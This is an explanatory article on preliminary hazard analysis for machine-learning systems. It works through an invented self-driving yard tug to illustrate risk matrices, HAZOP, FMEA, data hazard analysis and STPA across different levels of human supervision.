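# Preliminary hazard analysis for systems with machine-learning components: assigning criticality and choosing mitigations as the human's role changes

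## What a preliminary hazard analysis does, and what a learned component changes

Preliminary hazard analysis (PHA) is the first structured study of how a planned system could hurt people. While the design can still change, engineers list the hazards, rank them, and draw the first safety requirements from the ranking. *MIL-STD-882A* (1977), an early edition of the United States military's system safety standard, already has a paragraph on the method. The fullest public account of the procedure is in a later edition, MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). The Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) is that edition with a first set of changes.

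Safety engineers use "hazard" and "mishap" in narrow senses. A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm, such as a vehicle moving towards a person it has not detected. A mishap is the harmful event itself, here the vehicle striking the person. Dirt on the camera lens is a cause of the hazard. A team that lists "dirty lens" as the hazard will clean the lens but may overlook other reasons the vehicle could fail to detect the person.

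One of those other causes is the detector's training. A learned component is a part of the system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules, and some steps of the analysis suit it poorly.

### The yard tug

In an invented example with illustrative figures, a yard tug, a low electric tractor that hauls trailers around a freight depot, runs at 3 m/s among people on foot. The worst outcome of a collision is a death. A learned detector identifies a person in the camera images at a range of 15 m. The brakes slow the tug at 1.5 m/s², so it needs v²/2a = 9/3 = 3 m to stop. That leaves 12 m of travel, or 4 seconds, between the detection and the last moment to start braking.

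The 4-second margin is for a person standing still. If the person walks towards the tug at 1.5 m/s, the margin falls to 2 seconds. If someone steps out from behind a trailer less than 3 m ahead, the tug cannot stop in time, however good the detector is.

### From a blank page to a hazard log

The team begins by defining which vehicle, yard, people and hours the analysis covers. The tug's operating domain, meaning the stated conditions in which it has to work, might be a paved yard, wet or dry, by day and under floodlights. In ASEMS's *Preliminary Hazard Identification and Analysis* (2022), the UK Ministry of Defence tells its project teams to consider installation, maintenance, upgrades, emergencies and disposal as well as normal operation. The analysis should therefore cover a technician kneeling in front of the tug with its covers off, as well as a loader crossing the yard.

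The next step is to list the hazards. The Department of Defense has contractors start from the mishap reports, hazard records and test documents of similar systems. They then consider possible sources of hazards in the new system, including energy sources, interfaces, human error, and software commands that are issued when not called for, at the wrong time, at the wrong magnitude, or not at all. The British ministry favours a group session because discussion brings up hazards that even a well-informed person would overlook. It also tells teams not to rely on a checklist alone, except for standard installations whose hazards others have already studied.

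The tug shows why. The ministry's ASEMS checklist has an entry for insect, rodent and mould damage and, since the 2022 revision, one for interference with satellite navigation signals. It has none for training data. (The ministry does not claim that the list is exhaustive.)

For each hazard, the team writes down the causes and the worst credible outcome, meaning the worst that could realistically happen. It assigns the hazard a severity and a probability, proposes mitigations, and records everything in a hazard log. The log stays open for the life of the system, and the team returns to it after design changes, test results and accidents. Here is one entry for a version of the tug that drives itself with nobody watching. The headings come from the Department of Defense's list of log fields, and the contents are invented.

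| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Tug moving towards a person whom the detector has not reported |
| System mode | Driving itself, trailer attached |
| Causal factors | Posture or clothing rare in the training images; low sun; dirt on the lens; person hidden by a trailer |
| Effects | No stop command; tug continues at 3 m/s |
| Mishap | Tug strikes the person; death |
| Initial risk | 1C (Catastrophic, Occasional): High |
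| Candidate mitigations | Fenced walkway; lower speed; laser scanner that cuts the drive without using the camera; sounder; site training |
| Target risk | 1E (Catastrophic, Improbable): Medium |
| Verification | Track tests with kneeling, crouching and partly hidden dummies; scanner test with the camera covered |
| Status | Open |

Not everyone works in this order. In *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) outlined how teams that build AI products work, based on the 11 interviews and 9 survey responses they had so far. The preliminary analysis they describe is a whiteboard session across disciplines, and a smaller group, mostly safety engineers, usually assigns severity afterwards. Many software teams may not do even this much. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025)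 say that established hazard analysis is rarely adopted for products with machine-learning components, because it is laborious and depends on scarce experts. Theirs is a position paper, so this is informed opinion rather than a count.

### Ranking the hazards

The code "1C" in the log combines a severity category with a probability level. In the Department of Defense's scheme, Catastrophic covers death, permanent total disability or a loss of $10 million or more. Critical covers permanent partial disability, injuries that may hospitalize at least three people, or a loss of at least $1 million. Marginal covers injuries that lead to lost working days, and Negligible covers injuries that don't. The matrix assigns a risk level to each combination of severity and probability.

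| Severity | A: Frequent | B: Probable | C: Occasional | D: Remote | E: Improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Catastrophic | High | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| 2: Critical | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium |
| 3: Marginal | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 4: Negligible | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low |

The top row matters most for the tug. A hazard that can kill never drops below Medium unless the designers remove it. The standard reserves a sixth probability level, F (Eliminated), for that case, and training, warnings and protective clothing can never bring a hazard to that level. The question for the tug is therefore how far along the row the team may go. The step from C to E in the log is the team's credit for its safeguards. Credit is the amount by which an analysis lowers its estimate of risk because a safeguard exists.

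No team can confirm by testing alone, at the concept stage, that a rating of E (Improbable) is right. Under the standard, measured rates are preferable to verbal judgement, and Improbable means a probability of roughly less than one in a million. If the team counts encounters between the tug and a person, it would need about three million without a mishap, all typical of the real yard, to show at 95% confidence that fewer than one in a million ends in a mishap. The first probabilities in a PHA are therefore expert guesses, and the standard accepts verbal descriptions where data do not exist.

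### The order of preference for mitigations

The Department of Defense ranks mitigations by effectiveness, and a team should move down the list only when the rung above is not feasible or does not do enough. With the tug's options filled in, the order runs:

1. Eliminate the hazard by choosing another design. Fence the tug's route so that nobody on foot can enter it.
2. Alter the design to reduce severity or probability. At 1.5 m/s the tug stops in 0.75 m, and the time before braking must start grows from 4 seconds to 9.5.
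3. Add an engineered feature or device, such as the laser scanner. A runtime monitor, a separate device or program that checks the learned component in use and can force a safe state, also belongs here.
4. Provide a warning, such as a sounder or a flashing light.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

For hazards that could be Catastrophic or Critical, the standard advises against using the last measure on the list alone. The list has no separate entry for a better detector. Retraining the detector on more images is a design alteration that may lower the probability of a miss, but it doesn't change the tug's weight, speed or route.

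### Neighbouring analyses, and how an early error travels

PHA has three close relatives, and people confuse them constantly. They differ in timing and in the question they put to the design.

| Analysis | When | Question for the tug |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary hazard analysis | Concept stage | How could this tug hurt someone, and how badly? |
| Functional hazard analysis (FHA) | As early as possible, once the team can name the functions | What follows if "report people ahead" is lost, degraded or late? |
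| Subsystem hazard analysis | When a subsystem has a design to check | Does the camera-and-detector unit meet its requirements, and does it bring new hazards? |
| System hazard analysis | When the subsystems come together | What can detector, brakes, radio link and driver do to one another? |

FHA's severity ratings also inform the choice of criticality band, the class that determines how much safety evidence a function or component must have. The band sets the level of rigour, which is the set of analysis and test tasks that engineers must complete.

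This is why a mistake at the start does so much harm. *Towards Computational Functional Hazard Assessment (CFHA)*, by Mbaye, Hulse and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center, points out that a poor FHA leads to the wrong requirements, and so to poor safety even after rigorous testing. (Civil aviation uses "assessment" where the military standard uses "analysis".) Suppose the tug's analysts think only of people walking, and write the requirement "report a standing adult at 15 m". The test team stages ten thousand encounters with standing adults, and the detector passes every one. No test includes a worker kneeling to couple a trailer, because verification only checks the detector against its written requirements, and none of them covers kneeling workers.

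### What differs when a component is learned

An engineer can inspect ordinary software against a specification. Subsystem hazard analysis depends on this, and the Department of Defense has contractors trace requirements from the top-level specification down to the detailed design. For the tug's brake controller this is routine, because "stop within 3 m" leads to a pressure setting that somebody chose and wrote down. For the detector, the tracing stops at "report a person at 15 m". The next level down is millions of numerical weights set by training, and an engineer can't tell from reading them whether a kneeling man counts as a person. The standard still covers the detector, because its definition of software includes computer data as well as instructions, but engineers can't do one of the usual checks, which is to trace the requirement into the detailed design.

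What the detector does instead depends on its training data. If everyone in the training images wore orange, it may miss a visitor in a grey coat. This dependence also makes the probability of failure harder to estimate. Yu, Hulse and Irshad (2024), in *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation*, a paper from the US Department of Transportation written with NASA, explain that engineers often regard the failure rate of traditional software as unquantifiable, because its failures come from design errors and not from wear or chance. A learned component performs statistically, so its failure probability is in principle measurable. But they add that many of the expected hazards come from inputs that the training data did not cover. A miss rate measured on familiar images may therefore be accurate for those images but wrong for the yard in February.

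The detector can also be dangerous when no part has failed. In their example table, Yu and colleagues list two hazards for object detection, hitting objects the system did not detect and avoiding objects that are not there. Both can occur when the camera is clean, the processor is working and the code is exactly as built. An analyst who asks how each part might fail can miss both hazards, which is one reason some practitioners prefer STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a technique that looks for unsafe commands and missing feedback as well as failed parts. Mbaye and colleagues want functional hazard assessment to also cover hazards that arise from disturbances and interactions without any failure.

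Their larger point is that when a task moves from the pilot to the aircraft, handling it safely becomes a design problem. When a pilot flies into bad weather and handles it poorly, aviation traditionally treats the event as human error and tries to prevent it through pilot qualification. If the aircraft takes over that task, its designers must write requirements for noticing the weather, avoiding it and recovering from it. Severity also becomes harder to rate, because losing an unmanned aircraft over a city has different consequences from losing it over open country, and a single rating per failure may no longer be enough. Much of the information analysts need about operations and surroundings may not exist yet when they do this early analysis. Mbaye and colleagues propose combining data mined from past incidents, a formal model of the system's functions, and simulation that analysts can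 rerun as the design changes. The proposal is only a concept so far, and they concede that simulation takes a lot of effort to set up and still reflects the analyst's assumptions.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that a hazard analysis has the same structure for every technology, and that the difficulty with AI is showing that the claims in it hold. That seems right for the hazard log, because every heading in the tug's entry would also work for a tug with no learned component. A learned component makes the entries under causes, probability and verification hard to fill in honestly, and the list of hazards gets longer because it now covers the driver's old duties.

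### Four human roles

The person's remaining work determines how many of those duties move into the design. Four roles cover the range of human involvement, and the tug has a version for each.

| Human role | What the person does | Version of the tug |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Decides, with advice from the system | A driver steers and brakes; the detector sounds a warning |
| Approval | Approves each action before it happens | The tug proposes a move and waits until the driver accepts it |
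| Supervisory | Watches and can intervene | The tug drives itself; a remote supervisor can stop it |
| Unattended | Absent | The tug drives itself and nobody is watching |

Yu and colleagues use a coarser scale with three levels: human operation, mixed automation and full automation. The first three roles all fall in the middle level, where person and system share or trade control or information. They argue that mixed systems have the hazards of both human operation and full automation, plus a new class that comes from the interaction between person and system, though they don't claim that mixed systems carry more risk than the others. The finer division is useful because criticality schemes often depend on how far a system can act without a person stepping in. MIL-STD-882E, for example, sorts software into control categories partly on this basis.

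The physics is the same in all four versions, and so are the 4 seconds available to respond. In the advisory tug, the driver has to hear the warning, find the person and reach the brake within that time. In the approval tug, the driver consents before the tug moves, so that consent covers the people in view at that moment but not someone who walks out from behind a trailer halfway through the move. The remote supervisor has 4 seconds minus the delays in receiving the video and sending the stop command. In the unattended tug, the machine has all 4 seconds, but if the detector misses the person, only another device can still stop the tug.

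## Extending failure-mode and deviation analysis to learned components

The unattended tug relies on its detector, and whatever device backs it up, to avoid hitting people, so the team needs an orderly way to list what the detector might do wrong. Many safety engineers would start with failure-mode analysis and deviation analysis, which are both much older than the detector's technology.

HAZOP (Hazard and Operability Analysis) comes from the chemical industry, which has used it for about fifty years. A team takes each part of a design, states what it should do, and runs through guidewords such as "no", "more", "less" and "other than" to find ways it could deviate from that. FMEA (Failure Mode and Effects Analysis) works upwards from components. For each one, the analyst records a failure mode, its cause, its effect on the system and how to detect it. A variant, FMECA, adds a criticality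 ranking.

The reasons for keeping these techniques are mostly practical. Engineers already know them, and both appear in official standards, HAZOP in IEC 61882 and FMEA in the civil aviation guidance ARP 4761. Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, consider HAZOP easier to carry out and clearer to communicate than STPA. Chambers (2025), in *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, argues that adapted versions would let traditional engineers work alongside AI specialists and could help firms meet regulators' expectations, at least for simple systems. Chambers works for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, which funded the work but says it does not necessarily reflect HSE policy. A firm therefore can't assume that an inspector will accept the result.

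The techniques also produce tables whose entries a team can rank. *SaSeVAL* (2021) gives the example of a road-vehicle function that should warn of roadworks and hand control back to the driver. Under the guideword "no", the warning never comes and the car keeps control. This deviation gets the top severity rating because road workers could die, and the top controllability rating because the driver isn't supposed to be watching the road. Its exposure rating is slightly lower, so the result is ASIL C, the second-highest integrity level for road vehicles.

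### Putting the guidewords to a detector

HAZOP teams call each part of the system a node, and combine a guideword with one of its attributes to get a deviation. In a chemical plant, combining "no" with "flow" gives the deviation "no flow". For the tug's detector, the node is "report people ahead", and its deviations are listed below.

| Guideword | Deviation | Question for the team |
|---|---|---|
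| No | Missed person | Who could be in plain view without the detector reporting them? |
| More | Phantom person | What else in the yard looks like a person, and what happens when the tug stops for it? |
| Less | Confidence too low | Which real people would score below the threshold for stopping? |
| Late | Late output | How far does the tug travel between a person's appearance and the report? |
| Other than | Person reported as an object | Would the tug behave differently if it took a crouching loader for a bollard? |

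The team can do all of this without understanding the detector's weights. They can also record the missed person as a row in the FMEA. The failure mode is "does not report a kneeling worker", the cause is too few kneeling people in the training images, and the effect is that no stop command follows.

The detection column is harder to fill in. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) has a HAZOP entry for an autonomous vehicle whose camera sends no image, and one recommended remedy is a diagnostic that checks for a live feed. A detector that overlooks a kneeling man, however, may produce the same output as it would for an empty yard, so no check on that output alone can catch the miss. The same HAZOP entry also shows that the guide word "more" matters as well as "no", because the hazard it records is needless emergency stops, which can be dangerous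 in the middle of a road junction.

### HILLS: following a deviation back into training

A HAZOP of the whole vehicle can go no further than "the detector misclassified something." Qi and colleagues built HILLS (Hierarchical HAZOP-Like method for Learning-Enabled Systems) to continue the analysis from there. They divide the system into three levels and run a HAZOP on each. They apply the method to an autonomous underwater vehicle that has to find and enter a dock using a camera and YOLO, a widely used object detector. The analysis has 11 nodes.

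| Level | Nodes |
|---|---|
| System | User; hardware components; data transmission |
| ML lifecycle | Data collection; labelling; data preprocessing; hyperparameter setting; model deployment; localisation |
| Inner ML | Feature extraction; object detection |

(Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate.) At the innermost level, the team treats each layer as a node if the network has up to five layers, and groups layers into blocks by function if it has more. The team can skip this level if the upper levels already yield adequate mitigations for every hazard.

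Some guidewords needed new meanings. "Less", which might mean too little water in a chemical plant, here means too little data. Qi and colleagues also added "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" (an attacker has tampered with the data) and "incapable" (nobody can label part of the data).

Following one hazard down through the levels shows what the method adds:

1. At the system level, the hazard is an erratic trajectory that takes the vehicle into an unsafe area. With "no action", the vehicle does nothing while the current pushes it off course. The recorded causes are missing or corrupted sensor data, and the mitigations include acoustic guidance as a second way of sensing.
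2. Also at the system level, misclassification is a possible cause of crashing or failing to turn at an obstacle.
3. At the lifecycle level, the labelling node has the deviation "wrong label", which leads to low prediction accuracy because somebody labelled images incorrectly. The mitigations include a sanity check on the labels.
4. At the inner level, feature extraction can go wrong because of a badly chosen hyperparameter.

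Low prediction accuracy counts as a latent hazard, since it can't hurt anyone until the vehicle acts on it.

The first two steps are linked more loosely than a safety engineer would like. The paper's tables, which are extracts, list only sensor and data-flow causes for erratic trajectory, while misclassification comes up in the text. The rule for linking levels is also loose. If the same guideword appears at two levels, the analyst considers whether one deviation caused the other, but Qi and colleagues concede that this works only when the experts happen to choose identical words. Their alternative is a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes with probabilities attached, but the probabilities in their example are illustrative and they call its practical use an open challenge.

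One mitigation for wrong labels is to keep the classifier's reliability for critical objects above "X". For the tug, most of the effort in applying this would go into choosing X.

HILLS has been applied to a real research project, although the paper covers only perception and leaves out the learned motion planning. The paper doesn't compare HILLS with an ordinary HAZOP of the same vehicle, so the benefit of the extra levels is plausible but unmeasured. The added work is easier to estimate. Applying the eight new or redefined guidewords once to each of the 11 nodes would already give 88 deviations to discuss, and *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016) warns that HAZOP suffers from combinatorial explosion when analysts consider too many deviations.

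### Analysing the data before anyone collects it

If a labelling mistake can lead to a collision, the data set should have its own hazard analysis. *Assessing the Safety of Intelligent Systems* (Carter, Chan and colleagues, *Journal of System Safety*, 2023), which was funded by the US Army, proposes running an FMEA on the data's features, attributes and sources before collection begins, and using the results to decide what data to collect. For the tug, a row for "no kneeling people" would prompt the developer to photograph people kneeling in the coupling bay. Where gaps remain, the developer can create synthetic images or add a requirement elsewhere in the system, and has to report anything still missing to the certification authority.

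The example table for the data FMEA comes from CV-HAZOP, an existing catalogue of 1,469 entries. Computer vision specialists compiled it by applying guidewords to the parts of a vision task and recording the consequences. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020) recommends the same catalogue as a basis for judging how thorough a set of test data is. Because the table is borrowed, it doesn't show how the data FMEA would perform on a new aircraft or vehicle.

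According to *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, recommends safety analysis of a data set's requirements, design and implementation. The paper suggests HAZOP for requirements and design, and FMEA for design and implementation. In HAZOP, the guide word "no" might reveal that the data set lacks images of pedestrians at night. The paper adds that FMEA may miss interactions between failures.

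One of its examples shows why the analysis has to cover the requirements. The sample requirement is for images of pedestrians with no more than 70% of the body hidden, and the tests reject an image at 70.1%. A data set could pass all these tests without containing anyone mostly hidden behind a trailer. An analyst who applied the guide word "more" to the 70% would have to ask what the detector does with such a person.

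### Ready-made lists of AI hazards

A team with less time could start from the 24-entry list in *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023), which includes incorrect labels, poor choice of model, data drift and an inappropriate degree of automation. Tags on each entry show the development stages where it arises, whether it is technical, procedural or partly social, and whether it concerns the software or the whole application. At each stage, domain experts and data scientists strike out the entries that don't apply and record why.

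Schnitzer and colleagues use "AI hazard" to mean a root cause. Nearly all 24 of their AI hazards would go under causal factors in the tug's hazard log. Copying them into the hazard column would repeat the mistake of listing "dirty lens" as a hazard.

They tried the list on a neural network that looks for dangerous faults in power grids, by interviewing its lead data scientist and domain expert for four hours. The paper describes four of the 24 entries. The team could dismiss discriminatory bias quickly, because the only data were voltages and currents. For robustness, the process calls for a limit on how much performance may fall when the measurements are noisy, but the paper gives no figure. The exercise shows that the questions make sense to a developer, but it can't show whether the list would have prevented any problems.

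Failure-mode lists can also cover the operators. In *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*, a student project at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021) ranked failure modes of AI decision aids as low, moderate or high risk. The problems they studied, using invented scenarios, included operators' distrust of the aid.

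### The HSE scientist's four worksheets

Chambers would combine several established techniques. The example is a small self-driving flatbed that carries parts around a factory floor and steers by cameras and laser ranging, so it closely resembles the yard tug.

The new guidewords in the HAZOP worksheet include "misinterpretation", for a vehicle that mistakes a reflective floor for open space; "overconfidence", for one that attempts risky manoeuvres; and "bias amplification", for poor detection of dark objects. These are useful reminders, but they work differently from "no" or "late". With "late", a team has to work out what could be late, whereas "bias amplification" already names the cause.

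In the FMECA worksheet, the analyst scores each failure mode on its severity, its likelihood and how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the three scores.

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision system misreads its surroundings | 9 | 5 | 7 | 315 |
| Contaminated training data | 8 | 3 | 9 | 216 |
| Route planner fails to settle on an action | 7 | 4 | 6 | 168 |
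| Attack on the sensor input | 10 | 2 | 8 | 160 |

Ranking the vision system first seems right. But the attack, which is the most severe entry, comes last, below a planning fault whose listed effects are poor routes, erratic movement and longer journeys. A team that set its priorities by the product alone would deal with the plan
ning fault before the attack, so it should read the severity column separately.

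The fault tree works backwards from a collision to combinations of causes. Insufficient or biased training data appears on two branches, so an analyst who treats them as independent will underestimate the chance that both go wrong together.

The last worksheet is a layer of protection analysis, which multiplies the frequency of an initiating event by the probability that each safeguard fails when needed. In one scenario, the vehicle's performance drifts and causes a navigation error once in ten years. Four safeguards could then prevent a collision: anomaly-detection software (which fails one time in ten), a remote operator (one in ten), a separate laser-based system (one in a hundred) and an emergency stop button (one in ten). The estimated collision frequency is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 per year, or one in a million years. The target is one in 100,000 years.

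Chambers notes in the worksheet that the anomaly detector may fail together with the main AI if both learned from similar data, yet the detector still receives its full tenfold credit. Without that credit, the estimate rises to one in 100,000 years, which is exactly the target. Two of the other safeguards need a person to act in time, and whether they deserve credit is a separate dispute. Chambers also concludes that analysts cannot assume the layers are independent, so the figures are best read as an illustration of the layout.

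The case study's worksheets are labelled "conceptual", leave out hardware faults and contain no record of a trial on a working vehicle, so Chambers overstates the case study by calling it practical evidence for the method.

### Failures between a person and a machine

Most of these worksheets concern the machine. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025), Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn of Synoptix, a British engineering firm, start from the places where information passes between machine and person. They want teams to do this analysis during design.

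The method builds on an earlier idea of drawing the person and the machine as two loops of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which may run at very different speeds. The analyst draws the activity this way and marks every arrow that crosses from one loop to the other. The analyst then applies a general list of failure modes to each marked arrow, rewrites the relevant ones for the application, and traces their causes and effects through the diagram.

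The general list comes from two "lenses". One covers the machine's behaviour:

- **Accuracy:** how likely is an acceptable output?
- **Bias:** do the unacceptable outputs follow a pattern?
- **Variability:** does the same input give the same output each time?
- **Stability:** does a small change in the input cause a large change in the output?
- **Uncertainty:** how does the system handle doubtful inputs and report its own confidence?
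- **Robustness:** does performance fall off gently at the edge of the operating domain?

The other lens is the user's intent. The user may use the output as the designer meant, misuse it, abuse it or stop using it (disuse).

Their example is a hypothetical AI that advises air traffic controllers on the order of landings. It was inspired by an incident in December 2023, when an overloaded controller missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft with a fuel emergency. They analyze the link between the AI's recommendation and the controller's reading of it. The recommended order might keep changing, take too long to understand, or make no sense to the controller.

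They consider both the causes and the effects of the last of these. The cause could be data from the edge of the operating domain or a sequence that changes with every small update. The controller then loses the benefit of the advice, and after a few repetitions might ignore the system (disuse) or accept its recommendations without understanding them (misuse). They suggest mitigations such as a notice when the system nears the edge of its domain, training that gives controllers a realistic level of trust, and monitoring for unusual patterns of acceptance.

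The method's main strength is that it shows how the same fault can lead different controllers to make opposite errors. A HAZOP of the scheduling software might record only "output unclear" and miss this. In the advisory tug, one driver could likewise learn to ignore a warning that flickers on and off, while another learns to brake at every sound.

The method doesn't score severity or probability, so it doesn't yet produce a ranked table, and Larwood and colleagues give no fixed procedure for tracing a failure. None of the six machine questions covers the failure they trace, which is advice that the controller can't understand in time. They do say that the lists are incomplete and that other analysts should add to them.

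### Harm without a failure

Critics of all these methods object that a learned system can hurt someone when nothing in it has broken. In an example from *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026), a maintenance assistant retrieves an out-of-date procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No component appears to have failed when each is examined separately.

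Defenders reply that guidewords describe departures from safe behaviour and don't require anything to break down. This is largely correct for HAZOP. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* contrasts HAZOP's deviations with FMECA's failure modes, and *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes HAZOP as based on the theory that deviations from design or operating intentions cause risk events. In the maintenance case, if the team has a node with the intention "supply the procedure now in force", the guideword "other than" leads directly to the out-of-date document.

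FMEA is harder to apply because its rows begin with a failing part. But an analyst can still list "returns an out-of-date procedure" as a failure mode of the retrieval step. Pan and colleagues, who give this example, propose extending FMEA to cover interfaces, memory and how the system behaves, rather than abandoning it.

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) provides the best practical evidence. The team studied a prototype two-armed robot that holds patients in position for breast X-rays, and worked out the procedure with radiographers, engineers and people with disabilities. They then applied SHARD, a relative of HAZOP for computer systems that uses the guidewords omission, commission, early, late and value. Many of the hazards they found came from mismatched timing, premature actions and people misreading the robot's state,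 and the team wrote new safety requirements from them. However, they also used STPA, mainly for the human interactions, so the study can't show how many hazards they would have found with guidewords alone.

The defenders' reply is weak when the intended behaviour is itself unsafe, because a guideword only identifies deviations from that behaviour. If the requirement is "report a standing adult at 15 m", a detector that ignores a kneeling worker hasn't deviated from it. The team can avoid this problem only by writing the intention in terms of the outcome, for example "report every person near the tug's path early enough for it to stop". The objection therefore holds against a HAZOP of the detector's specification, but not against a HAZOP of what the tug has to achieve.

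### Three guidewords on the tug

With the better wording, the team can apply the guide words "no", "late" and "more" to the unattended tug. The risk codes are invented, but they use the Department of Defense's matrix.

| Guideword | Deviation and cause | Outcome | Initial risk | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Kneeling loader not reported; few such images in training | Tug strikes loader; death | 1C: High | Laser scanner that cuts the drive without the camera |
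| Late | Report comes half a second after the person appears; detector waits for several images to agree | Tug strikes someone who steps out 4 m ahead; death | 1D: Serious | Limit on delay; lower speed beside parked trailers |
| More | Shadow reported as a person; low sun | Sudden stop; someone walking behind hits the trailer; lost working days | 3B: Serious | Limit on false stops per shift |

The "late" row changes the distance the tug needs to stop, which the team may have thought settled. At 3 m/s, a half-second delay adds 1.5 m to the 3 m stopping distance, so the tug can't stop in time for anyone who steps out less than 4.5 m ahead. At 1.5 m/s with the same delay, it needs 1.5 m in total.

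The phantoms in the "more" row can cause frequent false stops. At ten images a second, an eight-hour shift produces 288,000 images. If one in 10,000 contains a phantom that stops the tug, the tug will stop for nothing about 29 times a shift, and depot staff will soon ask for a less sensitive detector. Raising the confidence threshold would reduce the phantoms but increase the misses. Waiting for six images in a row to agree would also reduce the phantoms, but it would add the half-second delay in the row above. The team therefore has to set the limits on misses, delay and false stops together, and test all three with the detector at the same settings.

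## Analysing commands and feedback instead of failures

All three of those rows begin with a detector error. In the supervisory version of the tug, a loader can die even when every part of the system, including the remote supervisor, performs as specified. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson developed STPA with such accidents in mind.

### Why start with control?

Fault trees and FMEA treat an accident as a chain of events that usually starts when something breaks. In the early 2000s, Leveson proposed instead that an accident happens because nobody and nothing enforced a limit that would have kept the system safe. The cause may be a broken part or a sensible command based on out-of-date information. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, describe FMEA and fault trees as treating safety as a component problem,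 and STPA as treating it as a control problem. An STPA team therefore starts by working out who commands what, what information comes back, and what each controller assumes.

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) gives a hospital example that shows the appeal of this approach. A model estimates the risk of sepsis in premature babies and alerts a clinician. An audit of the model alone could find its accuracy acceptable, and a baby could still die because the clinician trusted a poor alert or misread a good one. The danger arises from how the model and the clinician interact, so an analyst who examines only one of them may miss it.

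*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adds that the older techniques work best when engineers can trace a problem to a broken part and the system's behaviour is fixed, but AI often meets neither condition.

Ships that crews operate from shore are the closest published case to the supervised tug. Neurohr, Saager and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers*, cite a literature review in which STPA was the only technique applied with explicit attention to the link between ship and shore. The review only shows which techniques researchers chose, so others might also work. Neurohr and colleagues also describe a European risk tool for automated ships, listed separately from STPA, that explicitly covers the shore centre.

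### The four steps on the supervised tug

The team first agrees on the losses, meaning the outcomes that the people with a stake in the system will not accept. For the tug these are an injury or death (L1) and damaged goods (L2). It then names the hazards that lead to L1:

- H1: the tug is moving towards a person who is nearer than its stopping distance.
- H2: the tug brakes hard while somebody is close behind its trailer.

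*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) explains that inverting a hazard gives a constraint. H1 becomes "the tug must never be moving towards a person who is nearer than its stopping distance". At full speed, the tug breaks this rule whenever somebody steps out from a parked trailer less than 3 m ahead, so the team has a reason to lower the speed beside trailers before drawing any diagrams.

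In the second step, analysts draw a control diagram, with commands as arrows pointing down, feedback as arrows pointing up, and the controller with the most authority at the top. The tug's diagram, shown here as a table, has three controllers.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback | Process model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot manager | Sets the speed limit and the number of tugs per supervisor | Incident reports; delivery times | "No incidents, so the arrangement is safe" |
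| Remote supervisor | Stop; restart | Video, with a box drawn round each person the detector reports | "No box, so nobody is there" |
| Driving computer | Drive; brake | Detector's reports; wheel speed | Path counts as clear unless the detector reports a person |

A process model is the controller's internal picture of what it controls. For a person it is a belief, and for a program it is a set of stored values and assumptions. All three of the tug's process models are sometimes wrong.

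In the third step, the team checks how each command could be unsafe. STPA recognises four kinds of unsafe control action, shown here for the supervisor's "stop".

| Kind | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Supervisor sends no stop as the tug approaches a kneeling loader whom the detector has missed | H1 |
| Given, and causes a hazard | Supervisor stops the tug for a shadow while somebody is walking close behind | H2 |
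| Wrong time or order | Supervisor sends the stop when the loader is less than 3 m away | H1 |
| Wrong duration | Supervisor ends the stop while the loader is still in front of the tug | H1 |

These prompts closely resemble HAZOP's guidewords. A HAZOP team that made "supervisor's stop command" one of its nodes could write much the same table. But a HAZOP team may never ask who holds the stop button, whereas an STPA team has to ask before it can finish its diagram.

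The last step is to find loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could occur. Suppose the supervisor watches video from four tugs in turn, for two seconds each. Each tug then goes unwatched for six seconds at a time, which is longer than the 4-second margin for a person standing still. If the detector misses that person, the tug can pass the last moment to brake before the supervisor looks back. This can happen even when the detector's miss rate is within its specification, the radio link and brakes are working, and the supervisor has followed the depot's instructions.

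Having the supervisor watch a single tug helps, but does not prevent every collision. If the video arrives half a second late, the supervisor takes two seconds to notice the person and press the button, and the command takes 0.3 seconds to arrive, the response takes 2.8 seconds in all. That is fast enough if the person is standing still. If the person is walking towards the tug at 1.5 m/s, the margin is only 2 seconds, so the supervisor cannot prevent the collision even by watching the screen constantly. Halving the tug's speed raises that margin to 4.25 seconds.

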